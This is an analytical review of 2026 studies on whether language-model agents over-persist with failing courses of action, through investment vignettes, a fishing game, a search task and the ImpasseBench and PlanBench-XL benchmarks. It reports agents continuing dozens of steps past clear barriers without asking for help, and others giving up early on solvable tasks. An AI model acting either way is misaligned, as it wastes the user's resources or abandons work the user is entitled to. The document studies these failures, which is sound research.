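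Mattei (2026), in *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making*, draws on three preregistered human studies to argue that people stay with failing plans largely to protect their reputation and relationships, and that escalation fades when there is no audience or obligation. Mattei also found that voters reward decision-makers who stay committed. So any standing the vice-president would lose by abandoning Division A also counts as a future cost.

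The study has no control that could separate these explanations. All 2,000 runs use the same high-pressure scenario, and Barkett and colleagues compare the result with an even split of the money. A neutral executive wouldn't choose an even split, and the investor study can't serve as the control because its story, budget and stages are all different. The most useful addition would be a version in which the same vice-president holds options in the company as a whole. If Division A's share of the money fell sharply, that would suggest the original options caused most of the escalation. Another version could keep the original options but make the vice-president a newcomer who had never championed either division. The paper attributes about 44% of the variance in escalation to the identity-based framing, but the framing was the same in every run, so it can't explain any variation between runs.

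The model may also have been playing the role it was given. The prompt asked it to weigh the decision as a leader confronting sunk costs and reputation management, which comes close to describing the expected behaviour. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, illustrate how far a role can move a model's choices when there is no failing project. Their agents, all running on Llama-3.3-70B, repeatedly chose one of nine positions, where a higher position brought a larger reward and a greater risk of loss. When playing alone, agents described in their prompts as risk-averse chose position 3.1 on average, and those described as risk-seeking chose 7.2.

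The answers in the pressure study are also oddly distributed. The median allocation to Division A, 64.61%, is also the lower quartile, and the upper quartile, 83.60%, is also the maximum, so at least a quarter of the runs gave exactly 64.61% and at least another quarter gave exactly 83.60%. Of the $50 million available, 64.61% is $32.305 million, a strange amount to repeat hundreds of times, even though language models do repeat some numbers often. Whatever the cause, 2,000 runs of one prompt that mostly return a few answers are much weaker evidence than 2,000 separate decisions would be.

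### Whether the peer effect has held up

No one appears to have repeated these four studies on a newer model, and the 2026 work on groups of agents has not tested whether peers put more money into failing projects than hierarchies do. The nearest comparison is a study of framing. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a set of foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o agents, each with a profile taken from a real survey respondent. The agents decided alone, discussed as peers, or advised a leader who decided. On a version of the disease-outbreak problem, loss wording led to more risky choices in all three settings. On a second problem, whether an adversary had caused harm on purpose, a higher death toll made agents deciding alone more likely to see hostile intent, but the effect was not detectable among peers. Zhu and colleagues did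 not test whether the size of either effect differed between settings, but their results do not show peer discussion making either bias nearly universal.

Okada and colleagues also put their agents in pairs, where the midpoint of the two choices determined a shared outcome. Agents without an assigned personality chose slightly safer positions in pairs than alone (4.01 versus 4.26), though some of that difference may be due to learning, since the paired rounds always came second. After each round, the agents divided the credit or blame, and like people they claimed a little more credit for successes than blame for failures. But after controlling for the distance between the two choices, an agent's bias in sharing out responsibility did not predict how much weight it gave its partner's outcome, whereas the two were related among people who had played the same game. This counts somewhat against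 the idea that models escalate to justify themselves, which requires a sense of responsibility to affect the next choice.

Other studies find that groups of agents settle too early, which could make escalation worse. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts records of failed group work by cause. It lists 1,913 cases of premature consensus, including 571 in which the group settled on an early answer or followed a dominant advocate and didn't change course in later rounds. These counts cover only failures, so they don't measure how often groups settle too early, and the groups had not necessarily invested anything in the early answer. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compares groups of models with groups of people on a card-selection task, and finds that the models moved more strongly towards their peers' current answers. Following a better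 majority helped them, but following a worse one could quickly leave no one in the group holding the best answer. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), by contrast, agents on a simulated jury mostly kept their first votes, so discussion did little to change the outcome.

A group can therefore get stuck either because its members follow one another or because none of them will change position. Either way, the outcome depends heavily on their starting positions. Bertalanič and Fortuna, in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that debate among copies of one model amplified its errors and often did worse than a single copy on hard problems. But o4-mini's starting position on Staw's task was to move most of the money away from the failing division. If discussion amplifies that tendency, two peers should abandon the division together, which is what the swapped labels would imply. This evidence is only indirect,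 because agreement between peers could work differently on an investment case.

### Stages and roles, but no work

Staw's task is closer to an agent's situation than a single question is, because the model makes a choice, receives results and chooses again. In the two-agent study, it also has to respond to another agent. The pressure study has only one decision, so it is an ordinary vignette with a long background story. But the model never actually runs a division or works on the project, and the experimenters decide whether the first investment succeeds, regardless of what the model does.

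In that arrangement, the results don't depend on the quality of the model's choice, so a difference between the good and bad conditions must come from the results themselves. This is useful for research, but the model has no chance to misread its own progress, put off a check or leave a problem alone for too long. It gets a clear five-year report and a direct request to reconsider, while a working agent often has to decide for itself when to look again.

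*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) describes what can go wrong without that request. Its agents run a simulated company month by month, with tools for checking the accounts, forecasting and raising money. In one run, GPT-5.4 gathered information in the first month, relied on increasingly stale information for the next 27, and then disengaged until the cash ran out. In another, Qwen3.5-397B formed an optimistic plan without checking the company's internal records, kept reinforcing it with new forecasts for two years, and put off raising money until the cash was nearly gone. Both agents stayed on a failing course, but the paper's descriptions of these runs don't mention past spending as a reason. The two runs were picked as illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is.

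## Sunk cost in games and search tasks

The two finance agents stayed on a failing course, but the best move in any given month is hard to work out in a simulated company. Two controlled experiments from 2026 use simpler tasks, a fishing game and a search task, in which the experimenters know when switching is better. An agent that switches loses its progress in the fishing game but loses nothing in the search task, where its earlier work led nowhere. In both tasks, most of the models stuck with the worse option too often, by amounts ranging from slight to extreme, but it is much less clear that past investment was the reason.

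### The fishing-net game

Holton, Grohn and colleagues designed the game for people, 30 of whom played it in a brain scanner (*Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, 2024). The player fills nets with seafood and scores a point for each full net. Every round offers a quantity of crab, a quantity of octopus and a quantity of fish, and the player takes one of the three. A net can hold only one kind, so taking a different kind empties it first. Offers start at around 6 and drift a little from round to round, but each also has a 10% chance of jumping well above its starting level and a 10% chance of dropping well below it. A net usually takes seven or eight rounds to fill.

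In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) turned the game into text and ran five models through it 40 times each. Each run lasts 300 rounds. In every round, the prompt gives the rules, the model's earlier choices, the contents and size of the net, and the three current offers in random order.

Suppose a net with room for 33 holds 20 crabs when the crab offer drops to 2 a round. If the offer stays there, filling the net with crab will take another 7 rounds. The octopus offer is 6 a round, so emptying the net and filling it with octopus would take 6 rounds. Switching throws away 20 crabs but still saves a round. If the octopus offer then jumps to 11, switching takes only 3 rounds and saves 4 rounds.

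This calculation should include the 20 crabs, because they shorten the wait for a full net, but not the number of rounds the player spent catching them.

### The indifference point

A good player also has to allow for drift and jumps. As their standard, Holton and colleagues use a program that simulates many possible futures for the three offers and picks the kind of seafood that fills the net soonest on average. For any round, the program also gives the value of switching, V, which is the number of rounds that switching would save. V is negative when switching would cost rounds. The researchers then fit a curve to each player's choices:

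probability of switching = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bV))

Here a and b are numbers that describe the player. The *indifference point* is the value of V at which the player is equally likely to stay or switch, and it equals −a ÷ b. For an optimal player it is 0. A positive value means over-persistence, because switching must save several rounds before the player is as likely to switch as to stay. A negative value means the player switches too soon.

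| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when leaving a worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | fewer than people | none |

People held on until switching would save about three rounds, while GPT-5 held on until it would save four and a half, more than half the time a net normally takes. Waiting for a larger saving hurt GPT-5's results surprisingly little. It filled two fewer nets than people did, taking about 0.4 more rounds per net. Presumably the two thresholds seldom led to different choices on the offers that came up.

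Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the extreme case: it never abandoned a net in 30 of its 40 runs and abandoned one exactly once in each of the other ten. Molinaro and colleagues therefore treat its indifference point as infinite. The offers came in a new order every round, so the model can't have just been picking the first one listed.

Centaur, at the other extreme, is a model trained on data from psychology experiments to predict human choices. Its negative score probably reflects erratic play more than a consistent strategy of switching. A player who picks at random among three kinds of seafood abandons the current one two-thirds of the time, and Centaur's first reply often wasn't one of the options, so it had to answer again.

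An erratic player can also get a humanlike score. The indifference point depends only on the ratio of a to b, so it locates the middle of the curve but doesn't measure its steepness. Take one player with a = −3 and b = 1, and another with a = −0.9 and b = 0.3. Both have an indifference point of 3. When switching would save nothing, the first player switches 5% of the time and the second 29%. When switching would save six rounds, the first stays put 5% of the time and the second 29%. The second player therefore drops good nets and keeps bad ones more often. Qwen3 32B may be playing somewhat like this, as it was slightly less persistent than people but filled four and a half fewer nets. Molinaro and colleagues also attribute its resemblance to people to generally poor play.

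Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people on all three measures. But Holton and colleagues had published their data, so Molinaro and colleagues can't rule out that Gemini was trained on it.

### Over-persistence without a sunk-cost test

Molinaro and colleagues describe this persistence as the sunk-cost fallacy. The program gives full credit for the contents of the net, so a positive score means persistence beyond what the progress justifies, but it doesn't show what caused that persistence. A test of sunk cost would compare two nets with the same contents and offers, one that took three rounds to reach that point and one that took ten. None of the three measures in the table makes that comparison.

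The closest evidence comes from the human players. Holton and colleagues found that people grew more reluctant to switch as the net filled up, beyond what the program's values could explain. Either a sunk-cost error or a stronger desire to finish a nearly completed goal would produce that pattern, since a fuller net means both more past effort and less remaining work.

Holton and colleagues favour an attentional explanation. As a net filled, people responded less to both a collapse in the current offer and a rise in the alternatives, but their response to the alternatives faded faster. In a separate memory task, they were quicker and more accurate at reporting where the picture of their current catch had appeared on the screen, and those with the largest accuracy advantage were the most persistent in the game. A few patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the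 front of the brain, were less persistent than patients with damage elsewhere and filled their nets faster. On this account, people over-persist because they stop looking properly at the alternatives, which could happen even if they gave no weight to what they had spent.

A language model could also over-persist because it misjudges the odds. The simulating program uses the actual frequency and size of the jumps in offers. The models learn from the prompt only that offers change gradually and can sometimes jump dramatically. In the example that Molinaro and colleagues print, the record of earlier rounds lists only what the model took, so the model can't see how the other offers moved. If a model predicts that a collapsed crab offer will recover quickly, or that a large octopus offer will vanish, it has some reason to stay. Because the program uses information the agent lacked, it isn't a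 true reference policy. The human players didn't know the exact odds either, but they had about 25 rounds of practice first.

All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the agents companies use now. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning effort, so it did little or no reasoning before answering, in a game that rewards calculation. It isn't clear that more reasoning would have helped. Molinaro and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning only on their main task, a potion-brewing game. There, it cut the rate at which Qwen3 32B picked the same potion twice in a row from 94% to 69%, but raised GPT-5's rate from 93% to 98%.

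### Persistence with nothing to lose

The potion game is a useful comparison because players can change course without penalty. The player chooses one of six potions, tries a sequence of ingredients and learns whether it worked. Each potion has at most 24 possible recipes, so a methodical player who stuck with one would find its recipe within 24 attempts. In 144 free-choice rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion as in the previous round 93% of the time, usually the first on the list, and brewed it correctly in only 7% of rounds. Its median run had no successes. GPT-5.4, which played through a web page as the human players had, also tended to repeat the same potion and ingredients whether or not they had worked.

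Neither model had a half-full net to lose, so Claude may keep its nets because of a general tendency to repeat its last choice. This tendency looks like commitment when the game involves accumulating something.

Agents can also get stuck because they explore too little. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent pass arithmetic questions to one of two assistants for 50 rounds. One assistant was right 60% of the time and the other 50%, which the agent could learn only by trying them. GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B mostly settled on one assistant within a few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs it was the worse one.

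An agent can stick with the worse option even if it has no attachment to it. For example, an agent might always pick the assistant with the better record so far. If the better assistant gets its first question wrong and the worse one gets its first question right, their records are 0% and 100%. The worse assistant's record can never fall to 0%, so the agent never switches back. The loss is modest, since 50 rounds with the worse assistant yield 25 correct answers on average instead of 30. This error is closer to premature stopping than to sunk cost, because the agent stops gathering evidence too early.

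### Ten searches down a dead end

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built a task in which the earlier work is worthless and the agent loses nothing by dropping it. They generated 200 small fictional worlds for it, each with a question and a few dozen or fewer documents of about 18 words. The names and facts are invented, so a model can't answer from memory. (Other parts of the study vary the order of search results and the user's initial guess.)

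In one world, the question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead to the answer. The first two show that the curator came from the Halcyon Observatory delegation and was called Dagny Hollman. The other two show that Hollman left to start an organisation in Harrowgate in 1951, and that it was Cobalt Laboratories. A second, irrelevant trail runs from the Trials' organising committee through Ilsa Kalvane to a firm named Meridian Analytics.

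The agent can search the documents, which returns up to three results, or open a document in full. It has 12 of these calls before it must answer. Xiao and Yu compare three starting points:

- **No history.** The agent receives only the question.
- **Dead-end history.** The agent's record already contains ten searches along the false trail, each with the results that the search tool would really have returned. The agent didn't perform these searches. Xiao and Yu wrote them into the record as its own work, a technique known as a *prefilled history*.
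- **Neutral history.** The record contains ten searches for unrelated people and organisations in the same world, with the same number of results per search and a total length within 5% of the dead-end version.

The prefilled searches don't count toward the 12 calls, so the agent has the same number of calls available in all three conditions. Xiao and Yu count a *switch* when at least one of the agent's own searches returns mostly documents from the correct trail.

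The neutral history is the matched control. Any long record might distract a model, so a comparison between the dead-end history and an empty one would mix up two effects. With p₀, p_N and p_D as the switching rates under no history, neutral history and dead-end history, the total fall splits into two parts:

p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D)

Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, switched in all 200 worlds with no history, in 174 (87%) with the neutral history and in 47 (23.5%) with the dead-end history. Of the total fall of 76.5 percentage points, 13 come from having a long record at all and 63.5 from the dead end in particular.

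The effects were much smaller in the other eight models. With the neutral history, all eight still switched every time. The dead end lowered switching by 3.6 to 17.4 points in seven of them, including 15 points in Anthropic's Opus 5 and 5 in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The eighth, MiniMax M2.5, switched in every world. Xiao and Yu couldn't run a tenth model, Anthropic's Fable 5, because its safety filter rejects fabricated tool records.

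Several of these models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are newer than any in the fishing game, and the effects on them are modest. Still, a history of failed work changed what capable agents did next, whereas mentioning past spending had no measurable effect on Bose's model when the prompt made clear that the project was a poor investment.

### What counts as not switching

Xiao and Yu's measure doesn't distinguish over-persistence from premature stopping. It records no switch both when an agent keeps searching the false trail until its calls run out and when an agent sees ten fruitless searches, decides that the answer isn't there, and replies at once. Xiao and Yu don't report how many searches the agents made after a prefilled history or how often the agents answered correctly, either of which would help to separate the two.

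A further condition gives some evidence on this. Xiao and Yu prefilled nothing, so the agent did all the work itself. The search tool favoured the false trail in its results for the first five searches, then worked normally. The table shows how many runs reached a normal search and how many of those then switched, next to the effect of the prefilled dead end.

| Model | Fall in switching from a prefilled dead end (points) | Runs that reached a normal search | Of those, runs that switched |
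|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 63.5 | 12.5% | 96.0% |
| GLM-5 | 17.4 | 24.4% | 79.2% |
| Opus 5 | 15.0 | 99.5% | 85.4% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8.0 | 62.5% | 77.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5 | 21.5% | 79.1% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 6.7 | 38.8% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 | 58.5% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6 | 58.5% | 81.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 | 83.0% | 99.4% |

Qwen3-Next finished before its sixth search in seven runs out of eight. When it did keep searching, it switched in 24 cases out of 25. If it behaves similarly after a prefilled dead end, much of the 63.5-point effect could come from giving up early, which is the opposite of what the sunk-cost label implies. Opus 5 almost never stopped before a normal search, so early stopping is a less likely explanation for its 15-point effect.

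The two histories may also differ in a way that affects the count. In the Norwick example, the first prefilled search on the false trail lists a document from the correct trail, the one about the Halcyon Observatory delegation. The neutral history lists no documents from the correct trail. An agent with the dead-end history could open that document without searching for it, and only searches can count as a switch. The agent would probably still have to search for Hollman's later career, so this difference is unlikely to explain a large effect, but it might explain part of a small one.

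Staying on the false trail for a while may be reasonable. All ten prefilled steps are searches, so the agent inherits lists of documents that nobody has opened, and checking one or two before moving on is sensible. With 12 calls, it can do that and still change direction. The answer can always be found, whereas a coding agent's task may have no solution. An agent that never tries the correct trail has therefore made an error, whatever the reason.

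### Self-justification

If language models persist with a failing approach because of self-justification, they should be less likely to abandon one they started than one they inherited. Xiao and Yu tested this by rewriting the ten searches as a list of notes, one line per search. One version of the prompt presented the notes as the agent's own work so far, and the other presented them as a previous assistant's.

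None of the ten models showed a reliable difference between how often they switched after their own work and after someone else's. Qwen3-Next came closest, but it switched 8 points less often after someone else's work, which is the opposite of what self-justification predicts. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the models' switching rates may have had no room to change. For Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated difference is zero, plus or minus 1.9 points. Xiao and Yu report the same margin when they compare no history with neutral history, where these models switched in every world under both conditions. So these three probably switched every time in the ownership test as well, in which case the test couldn't detect an effect on them. Qwen3-Next's result is the most informative of the ten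 because its rate did have room to change.

The runs in which agents did their own searching are also evidence against self-justification. Every model except Haiku 4.5 switched in more than three-quarters of the runs that reached a normal search, even though the agents had done the wasted work themselves. But Xiao and Yu ran no version in which the first five searches returned neutral results, so the switching rate without a dead end is unknown. The runs that reached a normal search were also those in which the agent was still willing to look for something new, which may have raised the rate.

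Taken together with the near-zero effect of responsibility in Barkett and colleagues' investment task, this makes self-justification the least likely of the explanations.

### Copying earlier steps

Ten searches reduced Opus 5's switching by 15 points when they appeared in its record as tool calls. If Opus 5 did switch every time in the ownership test, the same searches had no effect when they appeared as a list of notes. The amount of wasted work was the same and mainly the form of the record changed, so the drop may reflect a language model's tendency to continue patterns in its own earlier output.

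Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this tendency directly in six very small models. When an agent's command fails, the surrounding software normally adds the command and the error message to the record, assuming the model will learn from the error. Gumaan compared the probabilities of four candidate commands before and after this addition. The probability of the failed command rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

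The record of a failure contains both the text of the command and evidence that it failed. To separate the effects of the two, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't indicate whether the command had succeeded. The text alone accounted for 83% of the increase. Replacing the command with a description of what went wrong removed about three-quarters of the increase. An instruction not to repeat the command made no useful difference. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it returned the model to the situation that had produced the mistake.

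Larger models have related problems. According to *DeLoop* (2026), Qwen3-8B tried to repeat an earlier call in 69.8% of tasks, and still did so in 71.3% when the software refused the repeat and returned the earlier result. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that agents did better when the software periodically deleted most of their history. Across eight tasks, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 54.4 with its full history to 68.9 with regular deletion. Replacing the deleted part with a summary worked about as well (68.8), so the gain seems to come from removing the model's old replies.

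Copying explains some details of Xiao and Yu's results better than sunk cost does. They also tried shorter dead-end histories, and most of Qwen3-Next's drop was already present after two searches. A sunk-cost effect should grow with the effort spent, but two examples may be enough for a model to copy a pattern. Copying could also explain why the neutral history affected Qwen3-Next. If so, the 13 points that the decomposition attributes to a long record would include some copying, and the two parts would be less cleanly separated than they appear.

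The main weakness of this explanation is that the experiments differ so much. Gumaan's largest model has 1.7 billion parameters, and Qwen3-Next has 80 billion. Repeating a command word for word is a simpler failure than pursuing the same line of enquiry with new search terms. Reasoning may also weaken the effect. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and planted errors in the record of their earlier answers. More planted errors made later answers less accurate, and larger models were no more resistant. Models that reasoned at length before answering were unaffected. This is consistent with Qwen3-Next showing the largest effect in Xiao and Yu's study, since they used the version that answers without extended reasoning. But it makes copying a less convincing explanation for a model such as Opus 5.

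### Following the prompt

The agent may simply be following the user's instructions. After the ten prefilled searches, the prompt in the dead-end condition tells the agent to "continue your investigation from where you left off" and then answer the question. An agent that reads this literally should continue along the false trail, because that is where the investigation left off.

Xiao and Yu state that the neutral history has exactly the same shape as the dead-end history, so its prompt presumably ends with the same sentence, although their printed example stops before that point. Even if the wording is identical, the control doesn't remove the problem, because the instruction points to the false trail only in the dead-end condition. The neutral searches jump between unrelated names, so an agent that follows the instruction has no trail to resume and must start afresh.

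The ownership test ends with a milder instruction to continue the investigation and answer the question, without mentioning where the agent left off. So the apparent absence of an effect on Opus 5 in that test supports the instruction-following explanation as much as it supports copying. The self-directed runs also fit this explanation, because they had no prefilled work to resume and most models switched readily once they reached a normal search. Xiao and Yu could separate the two explanations by keeping the dead-end tool calls and changing only the last sentence, for instance to a request to answer the question by whatever route seems best. If switching returned to 100%, the agents had been following instructions. If it stayed low, copying would be the more likely explanation, provided the agents were still searching and had not given up.

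## Continuing or stopping when the work is failing

In the fishing game and the search task, the agent always had something better to do, but in ordinary work it sometimes doesn't. For example, a coding agent may lack permission to edit the file that contains the fault, and only an administrator can grant it. The agent should then stop and ask for help, however much work it has already done. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImpasseBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents do this. Many continue for dozens of steps, though probably not because of sunk cost. On other benchmarks, some agents make the opposite error and give up on tasks that have a solution.

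### Twelve ways to block a repair

ImpasseBench starts with 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects. Chen and colleagues then introduce one of 12 faults into the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent runs its commands.

| Kind of fault | Faults | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent barrier | Read-only file system; no disk space; unreadable source code; no permission to edit the source; missing package; sandbox lost early | Check for a way to recover, then report that outside help is needed |
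| Verification limit | Unreadable tests; damaged Python installation; sandbox lost after an edit | Save the repair and say that it is untested |
| Temporary fault | One failed call to Git, the version-control program; two failed calls to the sandbox | Try again |
| Task mismatch | The reported bug is already gone | Check, then report the mismatch |

An agent has up to 80 steps per run, a generous limit, since 98.5% of runs with no fault or a temporary fault ended within it. Eight models attempted each applicable combination of task and fault twice, once with basic tools and once with an extra tool for handing the task to a human. The benchmark contains 19,371 trajectories.

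Even with the basic tools, an agent could stop honestly, because the command that ends a run has a field for marking the repair as unverified and another for explaining why.

### The step at which the evidence suffices

An agent that has taken 40 steps may have spent them on careful diagnosis or on a hopeless fix. To tell these apart, Chen and colleagues mark a step called t\* in each trajectory, the first at which the agent's own results are enough to identify the fault. A program finds t\* by fixed rules. For the persistent barriers, it is the first step by which the agent has seen all of the following:

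- k failed calls in a row;
- evidence of the cause;
- for a missing package only, a failed attempt to install or download it.

The value of k depends on the fault. One failure is enough for a read-only file system, because the error message includes the cause. A lost sandbox takes three, because a temporary loss causes two failures before the sandbox recovers, so an agent that has seen only two can't tell whether the loss is temporary.

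Suppose the system refuses an agent's edit at step 4, and a file listing at step 5 shows that the folder belongs to the administrator account. Then t\* is 5, and if the agent makes 30 more calls before stopping, all 30 count as calls after t\*.

The rule uses only what the agent has seen, as a fair reference policy should, but it ignores the value of a repair and the cost of another attempt. ImpasseBench limits the number of steps but doesn't penalize using them, so an agent whose only goal is to finish the repair loses nothing by trying until the limit. Whoever pays for the model's tokens, the small units of text by which providers charge, bears the cost of the extra attempts.

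A repair may also still be possible after t\*. In a follow-up experiment on different tasks, the agent produced no successful repair under five of the six barriers until a script restored the environment. Under the sixth, a missing package, it solved 46 of 100 tasks without help, presumably because it could still edit the code. Some of the work after t\* may therefore have been worthwhile in that condition. Missing-package runs make up only 6% of the persistent-barrier runs in the main experiment, too few to change the averages much.

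### Dozens of calls after t\*

Without the handoff tool, agents facing a persistent barrier collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, reaching this point, t\*, at step 7.5 on average. They then made another 38.9 calls on average. Only 20.3% stopped within ten steps of t\*, and 34.0% continued until they ran out of steps. All the improper actions that Chen and colleagues detected in these runs came after t\*.

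The averages hide a very wide spread between models:

| Model | Ordinary repairs solved | Calls after t\* | Runs that hit the limit | Runs that hit the limit with the handoff tool | Runs that used the handoff tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 11.1 | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 71% | 10.5 | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 56.2 | 41% | 1% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 59.5 | 49% | 12% | 82% |
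| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 66.0 | 90% | 26% | 69% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57% | 67.9 | 87% | 14% | 82% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51% | 21.9 | 1% | 0% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43% | 14.6 | 1% | 0% | 20% |

Skill at ordinary repairs doesn't explain why some models persisted longer than others. The two models best at those repairs and the two worst stopped soonest, while the four in the middle made more than 50 calls after t\*. Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and Kimi K2.5 over-persisted the most, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest agents now in use.

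Models that made similar numbers of calls could also behave quite differently. When the sandbox disappeared early, Haiku made 74.0 calls after t\* and Kimi made 70.6, but 79% of Kimi's calls were exact repeats of earlier ones from the same period, compared with 6% of Haiku's. Kimi's behaviour resembles the copying that Gumaan measured in very small models. Haiku kept changing its commands, although some of the reworded commands may have been trying the same idea.

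### A tool for handing over

The added tool ends the run and files a ticket describing the blocker, the attempts so far and the help needed. It came with an instruction to use it for persistent problems that the agent couldn't fix from inside the sandbox. Agents still reached t\* at step 7.5, but then made 17.5 calls instead of 38.9. The share that ran out of steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%.

The tool also caused a few premature stops, although across the eight models it made no clear difference to how often agents overcame temporary faults. In ten of the 816 runs where the sandbox failed twice and then recovered, the agent handed over the task without having repaired anything. Nine of these runs were Terra's and one was Kimi's, and in all ten the fault first appeared when the agent used its editing tool. Terra and Kimi met the fault in the same way in another 14 runs and kept working. This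 was clearly the better choice, since all 14 runs produced a repair and eight passed the tests.

Qwen3-Coder 30B, by contrast, seldom ran out of steps, but it usually ended the run with an unverified result and rarely asked for help. Chen and colleagues therefore added a monitor to the software around the model. If the record showed, for example, a refused edit, proof that the administrator owned the file and a refused attempt to change the file's permissions, the monitor sent the agent a message listing these facts and prompting it to review what it could still do. The monitor also offered a partly completed ticket, but the agent could still choose to carry on.

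They tested the monitor on 102 new tasks with five of the barriers. If the agent handed over, a script removed the barrier and let the agent resume. The monitor raised handoffs from 16.3% to 42.5% of runs and successful repairs from 7.6% to 21.8%, while success on unblocked tasks stayed at about 50%. The whole gain in repairs came from the four barriers involving files and disk space, where repairs rose from 7 to 85 in 408 runs. With the fifth barrier, a lost sandbox, the monitor sent no message, and repairs fell from 32 to 26 in 102 runs.

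A handoff also has to be useful to the person who receives it. GPT-5.6 Terra judged tickets from all eight models without knowing which model had written each one, and rated 74.1% as sufficient to act on. Nearly all the tickets explained what was broken, but those rated insufficient usually left out some of what the agent had already done or checked.

### Whether past effort keeps agents going

ImpasseBench can't establish a sunk-cost error, because none of its comparisons varies only past effort. The closest comparison is between an agent that loses the sandbox after its first successful command and one that loses it after editing the source code. The second agent has done more work, but it also has a repair to save, so the two should respond differently.

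The timing makes sunk cost an unlikely main cause. At step 7.5, an agent has used less than a tenth of its budget, much of it on finding out what is wrong. Past effort should have little influence this early, yet this is when most agents first fail to stop. Past effort could make the problem worse by step 50, but something else must keep the agent going until then.

The handoff tool is further evidence against it. Agents had taken the same number of steps by t\* with or without the tool, and still the share that ran out of steps fell by four-fifths. A defender of the sunk-cost explanation could reply that a handoff saves the earlier work from going to waste, and Arkes and Blumer thought that people honour sunk costs to avoid waste. But Chen and colleagues also collected the agent's edits when it ended a run as unverified, so the ordinary way of stopping preserved the work too. (The agents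 may not have known this.)

Chen and colleagues attribute agents' persistence to training that rewards completion. Developers often train coding agents by rewarding repairs that pass tests. If an agent is never rewarded for recognising an impossible task, training does little to teach it when to stop. This explanation is plausible, and differences in training could explain why the models differ so much, but the study doesn't test it. Doing so would require comparing the same model before and after such training.

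Agents may also have continued because it was unclear whether they were allowed to stop. The basic command for ending a run is called "task complete", and an agent that hasn't fixed anything might reasonably avoid it, even with a field for marking the result as unverified. The new tool and its instruction made it clear that stopping was acceptable, but the experiment added them together, so it can't show whether agents needed a new command or just the instruction. Unclear permission can't fully explain the results either, because both GPT-5.6 models and both Qwen models almost always stopped before the limit without the tool.

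Training and permission both seem more likely explanations than sunk cost, and copying may explain much of Kimi's persistence. A direct test would give an agent the same locked folder after 8 steps and after 60, with the same evidence and the same work remaining. Xiao and Yu came closer to this test with their dead-end histories, but they prompted the agent to continue from where it had left off.

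### Surrender on solvable tasks

The opposite error appears in *PlanBench-XL*, a benchmark by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026). Agents answer 327 retail queries using 1,665 tools, which they can find only by searching. A query might give some details of a customer's order, and the agent has to work out which intermediate facts it needs and which tools return them. Every solution takes at least five tool calls. The prompt states that each task is solvable, and the agent has up to 100 turns.

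GPT-5.4 answered 51.9% of the queries correctly and used 22.9 turns on average. Excluding runs that failed through interaction errors, 77.3% of its failures ended in what Liu and colleagues call surrender, a final reply saying that it couldn't determine, verify or provide the answer. In a harder version, where they replaced some useful tools with broken or misleading ones but always left at least one route to the answer, that share was 80.6%.

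The agent had been told that an answer existed and usually had most of its turns left, so it seems to have stopped too early, although it may have been unlikely to find the answer by continuing. Liu and colleagues tested this by telling agents to keep exploring whenever they were about to finish with a wrong answer, up to five times per run. Most models' accuracy rose by less than five percentage points. For a model that fails 70% of its tasks, a five-point gain would correct only one failed run in 14. Even these gains depended on the experimenters knowing which answers were wrong, which an ordinary user wouldn't.

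Giving up was therefore an error on the task as written, but the agent may often have judged its own chances reasonably. The deeper problem was choosing the right tool, and extra turns help little if an agent keeps failing to do that. Across four models, 78.0% of the unhelpful calls in failed runs came after the agent had already found at least one tool that would have moved it closer to the answer.

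Gemini 3.5 Flash failed in nearly the opposite way. It used 57.9 turns on average, and 90.8% of its failures ended with the agent still searching. It also made about 60 calls after t\* in ImpasseBench. OpenAI's models leaned towards stopping in both benchmarks. GPT-5.4 surrendered in this one, and the two GPT-5.6 models stopped soonest at real barriers in ImpasseBench, though Terra also made most of the premature handoffs there.

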